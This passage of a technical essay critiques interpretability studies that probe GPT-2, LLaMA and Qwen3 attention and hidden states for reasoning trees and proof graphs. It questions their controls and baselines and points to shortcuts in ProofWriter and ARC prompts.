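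A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before BERT. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network was about as accurate on the real labels (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

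The two checks can disagree. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate, against 96.3% on an untrained network. By itself, that small gap suggests that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network, so the probe on the untrained network was relying more on recognising individual words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the control too unlike the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control it always has the same label. The same is true of numbers, since 200 can be among the 5 smallest in one list but not in another, while its random label would never change. A nearest-neighbour probe with only 12 inputs would probably be bad at memorising random labels, which is a point in its favour, but such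 memorisation is not the main danger here.

The main danger is that a probe could score well from a number's size alone, without any comparison to the rest of the list, because small numbers are usually among the k smallest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether a hidden state, once patched into another run, will produce the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. For both models tested, the probes still did better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones.

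The same idea carries over to GPT-2: shuffle the labels among all occurrences of the same number. The only thing left for the probe to learn is how often each number is among the k smallest, and that is easy to calculate. If a number is larger than a fraction $u$ of the pool, it is among the k smallest with probability

$$P(\text{at most } k-1 \text{ of the other 15 are smaller}) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{15}{j} u^j (1-u)^{15-j}$$

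A simple rule is to label a number useful if it is in the lowest k/16 of the pool. The table compares this rule's macro F1 with the probe's.

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 48 | 49 | 48 | 47 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 50 |
| Rule that uses only the number's value | 81 | 86 | 88 | 89 | 89 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 96 | 97 | 96 | 94 | 94 | 93 | 88 | 89 |

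For small k the probe clearly beats the rule, so attention must reflect how a number compares with the others in its list. The advantage shrinks as k grows and disappears at k = 7 and 8. Attention based only on each number's own value could also produce the selection scores of almost 80 found there, so those scores can't show whether GPT-2 works this way.

The height score is more robust. Among the eight smallest numbers, a number's value is much less useful for identifying the eighth. At k = 8, the F1 for the answer itself is 94 on the fine-tuned model and 1 on the untrained one, so the last token's attention does single out the answer.

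### Attending to the answer and copying it

Attention to the answer is weak evidence of a reasoning step here because the answer is already in the prompt. A single head can finish the task by attending to the answer and copying it, if its queries and keys direct it to the right number. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a transformer with one layer and no feed-forward block to sort lists of ten numbers. The model attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written, and copies it. It compares the numbers only when computing the attention weights.

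*Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) proves that one attention head and a linear classifier can find the minimum of any list (k = 1). The construction gives each possible number its own value vector of +1s and −1s, and any two of these vectors differ in at least a quarter of their entries. Smaller numbers receive much higher attention scores, so the head's output, a weighted average of the value vectors, stays close to the smallest number's vector and the classifier can recognise it. For a pool of 512 numbers, the vectors need a length of 50, which is within the 64 dimensions of a GPT-2 head.

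Attention to a number also doesn't always mean that the model copies it. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained a model on lists whose numbers were closer together, one of its two heads learned to lower the probability of the numbers it attended to. MechanisticProbe averages attention over heads, so it can't distinguish a head that promotes a number from one that suppresses it.

### Could the probe detect a different procedure?

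One alternative to the tree is to rank all the numbers in parallel. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. *Tracr* (2023) translates RASP programs into transformer weights, and one of its examples is a sorting program. The program counts how many others are smaller for every number at once, and a second attention layer then moves each number to its place.

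In the list 7, 2, 9, 4, 5, the counts of smaller numbers are 3, 0, 4, 1 and 2. To find the second smallest number, the last token only has to attend to the number with a count of 1, which is 4. This method never collects the two smallest numbers, so the tree would be wrong if the model used it.

The probe could rule out the pure form of this procedure, in which the last token attends only to the answer and treats all other numbers alike. For k = 2, the selection classifier would then find only one of the two leaves. Its F1 would be about 82 and its selection score about 64, well below the 94 that Hou and colleagues measured. For k = 8, the selection score would be close to zero.

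GPT-2 couldn't run the program as written anyway, because the causal mask prevents the position of the 7 from attending to the numbers after it. A program that works with the mask can keep a running record instead. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that language models looking for the largest of several numbers compute at each position whether the number there is the largest so far. At the end, a single head attends to the answer. Much of the comparing happens at positions before the last token, which MechanisticProbe doesn't analyze.

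It is harder to exclude procedures in which the last token attends to small numbers first and to the answer later, but for a different reason. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to sort 16 numbers. All the models sorted lists of this length perfectly, but each had learned one of two procedures, depending on its random starting weights.

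In one group, removing the second attention layer made no difference. The first layer attends to several candidates, usually most strongly to the correct next number. When it attends most strongly to a wrong one, the model often still gives the right answer. Gatmiry and colleagues suspect that the feed-forward blocks select among the candidates, a step that a probe using only attention would miss.

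In the other group, accuracy dropped to zero without the second attention layer. That layer attended most strongly to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first. The first layer appears to supply an upper limit for the next number, and the second searches below it. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a larger number, the second layer usually shifted its attention to a larger number too, but only up to a point.

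GPT-2 could do something similar. Its lower layers might use the small numbers to estimate the size of the answer, and its upper layers might then look for a number of that size. Attention would go to small numbers first and then to the answer, as in the tree, but the model would never pick the largest member of a set. Gatmiry and colleagues also found two procedures for finding the minimum, which is the k = 1 task. The tree for that task is a single number, so it cannot distinguish the two procedures.

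Gatmiry and colleagues could separate the procedures because they changed the attention. When they forced the second layer of the sorting models to attend to a number they chose, the output almost always switched to that number. A similar experiment on GPT-2 could test the tree directly. Suppose the list is 7, 2, 9, 4, 5 with k = 2, and a researcher blocks the last token's attention to the 2 in the lower layers only. If the model selects the two smallest numbers in those layers and then takes the larger, it should now select 4 and 5 and answer 5. If earlier positions have already computed the ranks, it should still answer 4.

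## Facts and rules: the same probe on LLaMA

In the second half of their 2023 study, Hou and colleagues applied MechanisticProbe to questions in English. They used LLaMA 7B, an open model that Meta had released that February. It has 32 layers with 32 heads each and is far weaker than the models of 2026. They concluded that its attention contains information about the reasoning tree for both logic puzzles and school science questions. But most of the high scores can be explained more simply by what the prompts contained and how the probe's labels worked.

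### Logic puzzles and science questions

The logic puzzles come from *ProofWriter* (2020), which introduced a system that answers questions about facts and rules in English and writes out a proof. That system derives one conclusion at a time and adds it to the text before deriving the next. LLaMA had to answer "true" or "false" straight away. The dataset has 500,000 questions with answers and proofs, according to Ai2 (2020), the institute that published it. A small puzzle in the same style looks like this:

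1. Erin is cold.
2. Erin is big.
3. If someone is cold then they are rough.
4. If someone is young then they are white.

True or false: Erin is rough.

Statements 1 and 3 are useful. In Hou and colleagues' trees, the fact has height 0 and the rule has height 1, so this question has depth 1. A depth-0 question can be answered from a single fact. Hou and colleagues kept only questions of depth 0 and 1, about 70% of the data, because deeper questions often have more than one valid tree.

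The science questions come from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice questions from middle-school exams. ARC doesn't include reasoning trees, so Hou and colleagues used about 1,000 of its questions for which *STREET* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides them. One question is which event occurs on a daily cycle, and the correct answer is that the Sun rises and sets. The premises are that the Sun rises and sets once per day, and that sunrise and sunset are each a kind of event. Together they imply the intermediate conclusion that the rising and setting of the Sun is the event that occurs once per day.

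LLaMA needed solved examples in its prompt to do the task at all. On ProofWriter questions of depth 0, its accuracy was 50% with no examples, 76% with two, 82% with four and 54% with eight, so Hou and colleagues used four (4-shot). They also fine-tuned a copy of LLaMA for ProofWriter, training only its attention parameters, but considered the ARC set too small for fine-tuning.

### From tokens to statements

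In the number task, every statement was a single token. A sentence has several tokens, and so does the question, so the probe needs a way to turn many attention weights into one. For each layer $\ell$, the released code, *MechanisticProbe*, computes the weight of a statement $S$ in the 4-shot model as

$$\bar{a}^{\,\ell}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{q \in Q} a^{\ell,h}_{q,s}$$

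where $a^{\ell,h}_{q,s}$ is the attention weight that question token $q$ gives to statement token $s$ in head $h$. In words, it takes the largest weight that any question token gives to each statement token, then averages over the heads and over the tokens of the statement.

Suppose one head produces these weights (the question's "is" is left out):

| From question ↓ / to statement 1 → | Erin | is | cold |
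|---|---|---|---|
| Erin | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| rough | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The largest weights in the three columns are 0.30, 0.02 and 0.08, and their average is 0.13. Hou and colleagues describe this averaging in their text, but their printed formula also takes the maximum over the statement's tokens, which would give 0.30. "Erin is big" contains the same name and could easily get 0.30 as well, so the maximum would not separate it from "Erin is cold". They give this as their reason for averaging.

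As with GPT-2, averaging over heads can hide a specialist head, and averaging over tokens hides it further. A head that gives 0.9 of its attention to a single token in a ten-token rule adds only 0.9 / (32 × 10) ≈ 0.003 to the rule's weight.

Hou and colleagues also removed the attention block from one layer after another, starting from the top, and kept each removal as long as the total loss of accuracy stayed below 5%. This removed attention from 13 of the 32 layers for ProofWriter, 15 for ARC and 18 for the fine-tuned model, and lowered accuracy by about 2%. The probe uses only the remaining layers. This ablation shows that LLaMA can answer nearly as well without moving information between positions in many of its upper layers, but it doesn't show that each remaining layer matters.

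The scores have the same form as for GPT-2, but the released code processes the untrained LLaMA baseline differently from the 4-shot model. For the baseline, it averages over the question tokens instead of taking the maximum, keeps all 32 layers and leaves out the four solved examples. The baseline therefore differs from the 4-shot model in more than training.

### The scores

| Questions | Statements | Accuracy, 4-shot | Selection score, 4-shot | Selection score, fine-tuned | Height score, 4-shot | Height score, fine-tuned |
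|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 0 | all | 81.7 | 57.2 | 49.1 | – | – |
| ProofWriter, depth 1 | 2 | 94.8 | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| | 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 48.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| | 8 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 40.1 | 83.8 | 96.4 |
| | 12 | 90.5 | 26.2 | 32.7 | 77.6 | 93.5 |
| | 16 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 21.1 | 77.9 | 89.3 |
| | 20 | 88.4 | 11.1 | 15.8 | 80.0 | 94.1 |
| | 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 17.3 | 80.3 | 94.4 |
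| ARC, depth 1 | – | 56.3 | 97.5 | – | 61.7 | – |
| ARC, depth 2 | – | 55.4 | 96.5 | – | 53.4 | – |

The fine-tuned model answered 100% of the ProofWriter questions correctly.

The 4-shot model's selection score falls from 44.8 to 9.4 as the ProofWriter puzzles get longer. The score of 9.4 corresponds to a raw macro F1 of 53.3. If two of 24 statements are useful, a probe that labels every statement useless gets a macro F1 of 47.8, so this probe finds very few of the useful ones.

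Some of the fall probably comes from the probe itself, as it may have with long lists of numbers. About half the statements are useful when there are four, but only about one in twelve when there are 24, so the nearest-neighbour probe tends to label statements "useless". A fairer measure would rank the statements in each puzzle by attention and count how often the useful ones rank highest.

The selection score reaches its plateau by layer 2, while the height score rises until the middle layers. Hou and colleagues infer that LLaMA first finds the useful statements and then works out the next step. But layer 2 is very early for a model to have worked out which facts a proof needs, and a simpler explanation is that the selection score reflects words the statements share with the question. In the puzzle above, "Erin" links the question to statements 1 and 2, and "rough" links it to statement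 3, which is enough to exclude statement 4. Preferring statement 1 over statement 2 requires connecting "cold" in the fact with "cold" in the rule, and "cold" isn't in the question. In longer puzzles, more of the useless statements mention Erin or roughness, so shared words become a worse guide, which would also produce the falling scores.

*Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* examines written legal reasoning and finds that many of the long-range links between sentences may also come from repeated tokens. It reports only a weak correlation between attention weights and causal importance.

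### Telling facts from rules

The height scores on ProofWriter look much better, at around 80 for long puzzles and above 89 after fine-tuning. But this classifier receives only the useful statements, and at depth 1 the leaf is a fact and the node above it is a rule. So all it has to do is tell facts from rules. (When a rule needs two facts, the released code gives one of them the same height as the rule, but with one fact the labels match exactly.)

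A probe can tell facts from rules in many ways without a reasoning tree. Rules are longer and usually start with "if", and the code puts all the facts before all the rules. If LLaMA's attention varies with any of these properties, the probe can score well. In puzzles with only two statements, even the untrained model had a raw F1 of 100. The formula for the height score then divides zero by zero, so the 100 in the table is uninformative.

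An easy control would be to train the height classifier on the useful statements and then apply it to the useless ones. If it assigned height 0 to useless facts and height 1 to useless rules just as reliably, the score would reflect whether a statement is a fact or a rule. A classifier that had detected the reasoning tree should give no consistent answer for statements outside the tree.

### Perfect accuracy with a selection score of 17

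With 24 statements, the fine-tuned model answers every question correctly, but its selection score is only 17.3. One explanation is that the probe misses the selection, which could happen in a few heads whose weights are diluted by averaging, or in attention between statements, which the probe doesn't use.

Attention between statements could plausibly explain part of the low selection score, but not all of it. Because the facts come first, the tokens of statement 3 can attend to "Erin is cold", and the model could form the conclusion "Erin is rough" at the end of the rule. The question would then only need to attend to the rule. But a probe that always found the rule and never the fact would still have a macro F1 of about 82 and a selection score of about 66. For the selection score to be 17, the averaging would also have to hide most of the attention to the rule.

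The other explanation is that the model doesn't select statements this way, and the data allow a shortcut. The released code discards questions without a proof and proofs that treat a statement as false only because nothing proves it. In every remaining question, the facts and rules prove either the statement or its opposite. If no fact or rule contains a negation, they can prove only positive statements. "Erin is rough" must then be true and "Erin is not rough" must be false, so the presence or absence of "not" in the question determines the answer.

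In the puzzles that do contain negations, a model could look for any rule that ends in "rough" or "not rough" and compare it with the question. It would often get the right answer without checking whether the rule applies to Erin.

Two results fit a shortcut of this kind:

- Accuracy hardly depends on the number of steps. Hou and colleagues report 82%, 78%, 76% and 75% for the 4-shot model at depths 0 to 3, and 100% at all four depths after fine-tuning. (The 78% for depth 1 is lower than every depth-1 accuracy in the table above, a discrepancy that they don't explain.)
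- At depth 0, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 82% to 100% but lowered the selection score from 57 to 49. If better selection were behind the improvement, the score should have gone up.

Neither result proves that LLaMA used the shortcut, since a model that reasons well would also get everything right. A direct test would replace "Erin is cold" with "Erin is young" and ask again whether Erin is rough. Nothing would then prove that Erin is rough, and ProofWriter counts unproven statements as false, so the correct answer would change to "false". A model that only checks the question for "not" would still answer "true".

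### A tree for questions that LLaMA gets wrong

On ARC the pattern is reversed. The selection score is almost perfect at 97.5, but LLaMA answers only 56.3% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. LLaMA may find the right premises nearly every time and often fail at a later step, but whether the score supports this depends on which statements the probe had to reject.

The dataset contains no irrelevant science facts, because Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to test reasoning rather than retrieval and gave each ARC question only the premises its proof needs. The useless statements come from how *MechanisticProbe* builds its prompts. The dataset divides each problem into numbered pieces, including the question itself and the four answer options. The code treats all these pieces as statements, then adds the question and options again at the end of the prompt.

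For the question about the Sun, the prompt contains nine statements:

- three premises, which count as useful
- the question and four options, which count as useless
- the intermediate conclusion, which counts as useful

So the probe has to separate text that appears again at the end of the prompt from text that doesn't. This is easy because language models commonly have heads that attend to earlier copies of the text they are processing. The useless statements overlap most with the question, rather than the useful ones as we might expect, so overlap alone is enough to get a high score. LLaMA could produce this pattern without having learned anything about the Sun, so the high score is consistent with the low accuracy.

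The list also shows a problem with the height score. The nodes of these trees are input statements, so the intermediate conclusion has to be in the prompt, where LLaMA can read it without deriving it. The height classifier only has to distinguish premises at the start of the prompt from a conclusion that comes after the options. Even a perfect score would not show that LLaMA had performed the step, and the actual scores are 62 and 53.

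A better test would add true but unnecessary facts on the same topic, such as how long the Moon takes to orbit Earth, and leave out the intermediate conclusion. The researcher could then look for that conclusion in the residual stream.

Models that write out their reasoning can also choose the right answer without producing the right tree. Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an older language model, to produce both an answer and a reasoning graph. On ARC, it chose the right option 93.5% of the time but reproduced the annotated graph only 17.1% of the time. Their measure counts even small deviations as errors, so many of the other graphs may still have been reasonable.

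### Correlations with accuracy

Hou and colleagues then tested whether LLaMA answers more accurately when the probe finds a clearer tree. They drew 2,048 random sets of 64 to 128 ProofWriter questions and measured the 4-shot model's accuracy and both probing scores on each set. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.27 with the selection score and 0.71 with the height score. The two scores were uncorrelated. They took the 0.71 correlation to mean that LLaMA is more likely to answer correctly when the probe can detect its reasoning steps.

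A correlation of 0.71 is substantial, but both quantities could depend on the kind of puzzle. In the released code, the sets mix puzzles of different lengths. Short puzzles have higher accuracy and higher height scores, so a set with many of them will score high on both. Length is probably not the only factor, because the selection score falls even more steeply with length but correlates only weakly with accuracy. Puzzles also differ in wording and in how many facts their rules need, which could affect both the answers and how easily a probe separates facts from rules.

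The code also measures accuracy and attention in separate runs, with different solved examples in the prompt, so the attention in one run can't have caused the answer in the other. The two runs share only the model and the puzzles, so the correlation reflects which puzzles are easy for LLaMA and which are easy for the probe. Intervening on the relevant heads could have tested whether LLaMA uses the tree, but Hou and colleagues removed heads only in GPT-2.

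### Negating a useless statement

Their last test measured robustness by negating one useless statement in each puzzle, turning "Erin is big" into "That Erin is big is false". The right answer stays the same, so a model that ignores useless statements should not be affected. Accuracy fell by around 10% in sets with a height score below 0.7 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and rose by around 4% in sets with high scores. Hou and colleagues conclude that LLaMA's predictions are more reliable when its attention encodes the correct tree.

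The rise is odd, because a model that ignores the statement should not improve either. The released code also seems to run a different test from the one the paper describes. It is supposed to skip statements in the proof, but it searches for the text of the sentence in a proof that contains only labels such as "triple1". It never finds a match, so it always negates the first sentence of the puzzle, even if the proof needs it.

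The puzzle about Erin begins with "Erin is cold". If that sentence is negated, nothing proves that Erin is rough, so a model that follows the tree should change its answer to "false". The code would count that change as an error. A model that only checked the question for the word "not" would keep its old answer and appear more robust.

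## Proof graphs in recent language models: hidden states and attention heads

The LLaMA proofs were so short that a probe could score well just by telling facts from rules. Studies from 2025 and 2026 follow longer proofs in newer models and don't rely on attention maps alone. Some train probes on hidden states (the residual stream at a given layer). Others patch individual attention heads while a model writes out its reasoning.

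### A proof as a graph

Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *From Chains to DAGs*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, in which every edge has a direction and no path leads back to its start. The proofs again come from ProofWriter. One of them gets from "Fiona is cold" to "Fiona is nice":

| Statement | Premises | Depth |
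|---|---|---|
| Fiona is cold | given in the puzzle | 0 |
| Fiona is green | cold | 1 |
| Fiona is young | green | 2 |
| Fiona is smart | green, young | 3 |
| Fiona is red | smart | 4 |
| Fiona is nice | green, red | 5 |

The statements are the nodes. Each use of a rule adds an edge from every premise to the conclusion, which makes seven edges here. Rules are not nodes, so a probe can't succeed just by distinguishing rules from facts. "Fiona is green" supports three later conclusions, so the proof graph is not a tree.

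Let $r(v)$ be the length of the longest path from node $v$ to the final conclusion. The depth of the node is

$$d_v = \max_u r(u) - r(v)$$

For "Fiona is green", $r$ is 4, because the longest path to "nice" runs through "young", "smart" and "red", although an edge also leads there directly. The largest $r$ in the proof is 5, so the depth of "Fiona is green" is 5 − 4 = 1. Depth and height are the same throughout this proof. They would differ if the last step also needed a fact from the puzzle, because that fact would have height 0 but depth 4.

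The distance between two nodes is the length of the longest path from one to the other, and is undefined if there is no path. Two nodes are adjacent if an edge joins them. For example, "green" and "nice" are adjacent but have a distance of 4.

### From hidden states to edges

For each node, Zhong and colleagues give the model all the facts and rules of the puzzle, followed by the node's statement, but leave out the question. They average the hidden states over the statement's tokens to get one vector $z_v$ for each node and layer.

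The depth probe multiplies this vector by a learned vector $w$, so its prediction is $\hat d_v = w \cdot z_v$. Training uses pairs of nodes from the same proof in which $u$ is one level deeper than $v$, and minimizes

$$\log\big(1 + \exp(-(\hat d_u - \hat d_v))\big)$$

This loss is 0.13 if $u$ scores two points higher than $v$ and 2.13 if $u$ scores two points lower. The probe therefore learns the order of the nodes rather than their exact depths. A second probe predicts the distance between two nodes from the absolute differences between their vectors. The current version of the paper adds a third probe, for adjacency.

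The first version assembled the graph from depth and distance alone:

1. Join two nodes if their predicted distance is at most $\tau_{\text{dist}}$ and their predicted depths differ by at most $\tau_{\text{gap}}$.
2. Point the edge towards the node with the greater predicted depth.

An edge-level F1 score then measures how well the recovered edges match those of the proof. An edge counts as correct only if its direction also matches.

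Even perfect probes would not recover the Fiona proof this way. Suppose that every predicted depth and distance is exactly right, and that $\tau_{\text{gap}}$ is too large to exclude anything:

| $\tau_{\text{dist}}$ | Edges drawn | Correct edges | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 14 | 7 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
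| 5 | 15 | 7 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

With a threshold of 1, the rule misses the edge from "green" to "nice". A threshold of 4 includes that edge but adds seven false ones. In the last row, the rule joins every pair of nodes and the F1 score is still 0.64, so a fair baseline for a recovered graph would put the nodes in order and join every pair.

Zhong and colleagues found that the F1 score rose sharply as they loosened the distance threshold, then levelled off over a wide range of thresholds. They take this plateau as a sign that the recovered graphs are robust. It could also mean that the rule was already joining a large share of all pairs, so that loosening it further changed little. Recall was higher than precision in every layer, which fits this second explanation.

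The adjacency probe targets the edges directly, but it may not need much information beyond depth. In these proofs, 90% of the node pairs one level apart are adjacent, so anyone who knows the order of the statements can guess many of the edges.

### Why the middle layers score highest

The F1 scores rise through the early layers, peak in the middle and decline slightly towards the end. In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, the graph is easiest to recover near layer 25. Zhong and colleagues publish the scores only as charts, but they describe one proof with six edges in detail. At layer 0, the order of the nodes is unstable and many edges point the wrong way. At layer 22, the method recovers five of the six edges, compared with four in the first version of the paper.

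The depth probe's accuracy peaks in earlier layers for shallow nodes and in later layers for deep ones. We would expect this if the model needed more layers to connect a statement to facts that are more steps away, and it is the study's strongest hint that successive layers follow the steps of the proof. Larger models also scored higher. Extra training in following instructions or in reasoning made little difference for models with 4 billion parameters.

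The decline in the last layers may come from the probes. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* probed DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures. Euclidean probes got much worse at the final layer, but hyperbolic probes did not. In hyperbolic space, the room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with each level. So a model can still encode a proof's structure in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly.

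### What the three baselines rule out

Zhong and colleagues compare their probes with three baselines:

- **Node only:** the model reads the statement without the facts and rules. The probes still found a weak signal, mainly for distance.
- **Bag of words:** word counts replace the hidden states. The scores were near chance.
- **Shuffled labels:** the depths and distances are randomly reassigned before training. The scores dropped to almost zero.

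These results show that the probes depend on how the model processes the puzzle and did not simply memorize their training labels. But none of the baselines tests for easier ways of using the puzzle text. For example, "Fiona is cold" appears word for word among the facts, so an attention head that matches earlier copies of a phrase could mark it as a starting point.

The depth probe reads a single direction in the hidden states, and that direction could also reflect how improbable a statement is under the model. A statement already in the input is highly probable, one that follows from a single rule is slightly less so, and one that takes five steps may be almost as improbable as an arbitrary statement. Improbability would then rise with proof depth. Comparing the depth scores with the probability the model assigns to each statement would test this.

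There is a larger gap between the experiment and the conclusion that models reason in graphs. The researchers supply every correct statement, including intermediate conclusions such as "Fiona is red", so the model never has to come up with them. The LLaMA prompts for science questions had the same weakness. Each statement also goes through the model in a separate run, so the recovered graph combines six runs and need not exist in any one of them. The input leaves out the question, so the hidden states can't reflect a search for its answer. They may reflect an ability to relate a statement to the facts, but a model with that ability could still answer the question by a shortcut.

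### Steering towards the correct graph

The current version of the paper also applies the probes while a model writes its own reasoning. The F1 score rose as the model wrote in Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more, but stayed low in the smallest model. Models with higher scores also tended to give more correct answers. Part of the rise may be because a longer text usually contains more statements from the proof.

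The pattern was noisier on school maths problems and on programming tasks. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, extracted the graphs for the maths problems from worked solutions. The graph for each programming task came from a single reference program, although a different program might be equally correct.

To find out whether the structure affects the answer, Zhong and colleagues intervened on Qwen3-4B:

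1. They paused the model partway through its written reasoning and located the passages that state nodes of the correct proof.
2. They calculated a small change to the hidden states of these passages at layer 21 that would bring the three probes' predictions closer to the correct graph.
3. They made the change and let the model continue.

The test covered 363 questions that the model had initially answered wrongly. Without steering, 47 continuations (13%) reached the right answer, presumably because the model picks its words partly at random. With steering, 63 did (17%), and with repeated interventions, 73 did (20%). If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 47 and 63 about one time in ten, and a gap as large as that between 47 and 73 about one time in a hundred. The researchers had chosen their settings on other examples, so the gains are less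 likely to come from a lucky choice of settings.

The improvement does not show that the model uses the graph. Zhong and colleagues compare steering only with no steering and report no control in which they push the hidden states in a random direction. The prompt asks for "true" or "false", and all the selected answers were wrong at first, so any disturbance that changes the model's answer would tend to correct it.

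Second, the correct graph contains information about the answer. It identifies which of the model's statements belong to a valid proof and which one is the conclusion. If the final node is "Fiona is nice", marking that statement as the deepest could give the model the answer, even if the rest of the graph had no effect.

Two useful controls would be a random change of the same size to the same passages, and a graph that keeps the conclusion in place but shuffles the depths and edges of the other nodes. If the correct graph worked better than both, the gain would be much harder to explain without the structure of the proof.

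### Patching the decisions in a written deduction

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, worked with individual steps instead of whole graphs. Their puzzles use single letters, such as "K is true" and "If K then P". Solved examples in the prompt show the model how to write each deduction as a line with the premises, then the rule, then the new conclusion.

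The first step was to find the tokens that the models predicted with the least certainty. Most of these determined which premise to pick, whether to stop adding premises, or which rule to apply. The other tokens in each line are mostly formatting or copied text.

The choice of a rule can be studied with two prompts. In the first, K is true and Rule 1 is "If K then P". The model has already written that it will use K, so the next token should be "1". In the second, corrupted prompt, Rule 1 has a premise that is not known to be true and Rule 2 is "If K then P", so the next token should be "2".

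Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for "1" minus its score for "2", before the softmax. The researchers copy a head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run and compute its sufficiency:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

If $\Delta$ is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 3 after patching, the sufficiency is 7/8, or 0.875. To measure necessity, they patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. The same kind of fraction measures how much of the clean behaviour remains, so a low value means the head is necessary.

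Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 heads. Patching the top 30 for a given decision (about 3%) restored nearly all of the difference for choosing premises and rules, and roughly 60% to 85% for the decision to stop. The heads were chosen on one set of puzzles and tested on another. Results were similar in other models and in two formats closer to ordinary English. One head in Llama accounted for more than 30% of the effect for choosing a rule.

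These patches apply at the token just before the decision. That token is the same in both prompts, so any information about how the prompts differ must reach it through attention. Patching all 1,024 heads there would therefore restore the choice completely. Nguyen and colleagues found that patching a small fraction of them nearly does so. Their result identifies the heads that bring the choice to this position, but the model may have computed it at an earlier one, such as the end of the matching rule.

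Heads that collect the facts and rules from the prompt are in earlier layers, and most had much weaker effects. Several heads seem to gather the same information, so replacing a few of them changes little. This makes the first half of a step harder to trace than the second.

### Heads that follow the order of steps

Breadth-first search and depth-first search can build the same proof in different orders. Breadth-first search draws every conclusion one step away before going further, while depth-first search follows one line of reasoning as far as it can. Nguyen and colleagues looked for heads that track this choice by changing the order of steps in the solved examples while keeping the new puzzle the same.

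The effects were smaller, less consistent and spread over more heads than for the three decisions. When the researchers reworded the format, only one or two of the three highest-ranked heads that favour a particular order stayed the same. The evidence for heads that select a premise or a rule is much stronger than the evidence for any that follow an overall plan.

### What breaks when the heads are removed

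Nguyen and colleagues also set the outputs of the most important heads to zero throughout the text. Removing about 3% of heads, selected across the three decisions, reduced the share of correct steps on the letter puzzles to nearly zero in every model. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did far less damage.

Microsoft's Phi-4 still produced perfectly formatted lines after this removal, but none of its steps on these puzzles were correct, so the heads matter for the content of the proof and not just its layout. In Qwen3-4B, only 9% of the outputs kept the right format, so the same heads also seem to support the layout in that model.

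One of Phi-4's answers suggests that the damage goes beyond logic. The puzzle is about invented creatures, including a "jompus". Without the heads, the model writes about a "pmpus" and a "lmpus", neither of which is in the puzzle, and applies rules for one creature to another. It appears no longer able to read names from the prompt correctly. Scores on a test of general knowledge also fell, though less than on the logic puzzles. The heads may therefore retrieve words from the context for many purposes, including choosing the next step of a proof.

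### Attention between written sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied longer and less regular reasoning. They gave ten difficult maths problems to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, and the solutions averaged 144 sentences.

For each head, the researchers averaged the attention weights between all tokens of one sentence and all tokens of another, producing a smaller map of attention between sentences. They then measured how much attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four positions later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few sentences and largely ignore the rest. The heads that did so on half of the problems tended to do the same on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67.

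Receiver heads attend most to sentences that announce a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to sentences that carry out a calculation. If their attention mapped the proof, the most attended sentences should be results that later steps build on. Attention may reveal how the text is organized, but that structure differs from the one that connects premises to conclusions.

Bogdan and colleagues measured a sentence's influence by having the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times without it. They compared each sentence's influence on later ones with the attention it received from receiver heads. The average correlation was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the rankings. They also point out that a sentence's position affects how much attention it gets.

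A third method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change in each later sentence. This gives each pair of sentences its own value, which a graph needs for its edges. These values had a correlation of 0.20 with the results from repeated continuations, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. As with zeroed heads, some of the changes may be side effects of the intervention.

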